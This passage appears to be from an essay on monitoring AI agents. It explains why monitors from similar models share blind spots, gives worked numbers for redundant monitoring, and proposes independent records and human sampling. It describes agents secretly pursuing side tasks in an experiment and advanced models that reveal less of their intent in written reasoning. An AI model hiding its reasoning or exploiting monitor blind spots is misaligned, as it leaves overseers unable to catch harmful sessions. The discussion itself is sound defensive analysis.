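*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers some evidence that this problem is growing. It measured how often models make the same mistakes, beyond the overlap expected from their accuracy alone, and found more overlap among more capable models. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. These were mistakes on test questions, not failures to notice an attack, so the result may not carry over fully to monitors. But the trend is still a concern because companies tend to choose their most capable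 models as monitors.

A second monitor can add much less when it tends to miss the same sessions as the first. Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of harmful sessions, and there are ten harmful sessions a day. If their misses are independent, together they catch 99% and miss about one session every ten days. If the second monitor catches only a fifth of what the first misses, together they catch 92% and miss almost one a day. An auditor who tested each monitor separately would get 90% for both in either case, so the auditor has to run both on the same sessions and compare what they missed.

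An older, weaker monitor might make different mistakes, but it may also understand less. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents worked on an extra task alongside their assigned one while another model tried to detect this. The monitor's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. In March, people objected that OpenAI was using its latest model to watch copies of itself. A researcher there accepted the concern and replied that the company checked each run several times with different monitors, some of them older. That seems sensible, although models from one company may share much of their training.

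A monitor can also become less effective without changing. It gets much of its information from the agent's written reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that advanced models such as Astra have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. A monitor that caught 90% of the planted cases in last year's audit may catch fewer today because the agents write down less of what they intend.

The best protection is evidence that comes from neither model, such as the bank's payment records. People can also read a small random sample of sessions before seeing the monitor's verdict, so that it doesn't influence their judgment. At ten minutes each, 50 sessions a day take one person a little over eight hours. The sample is far too small to catch a particular harmful session among a million, but a person who reads it every day may notice that the agents have started doing something strange that no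 test case covers.
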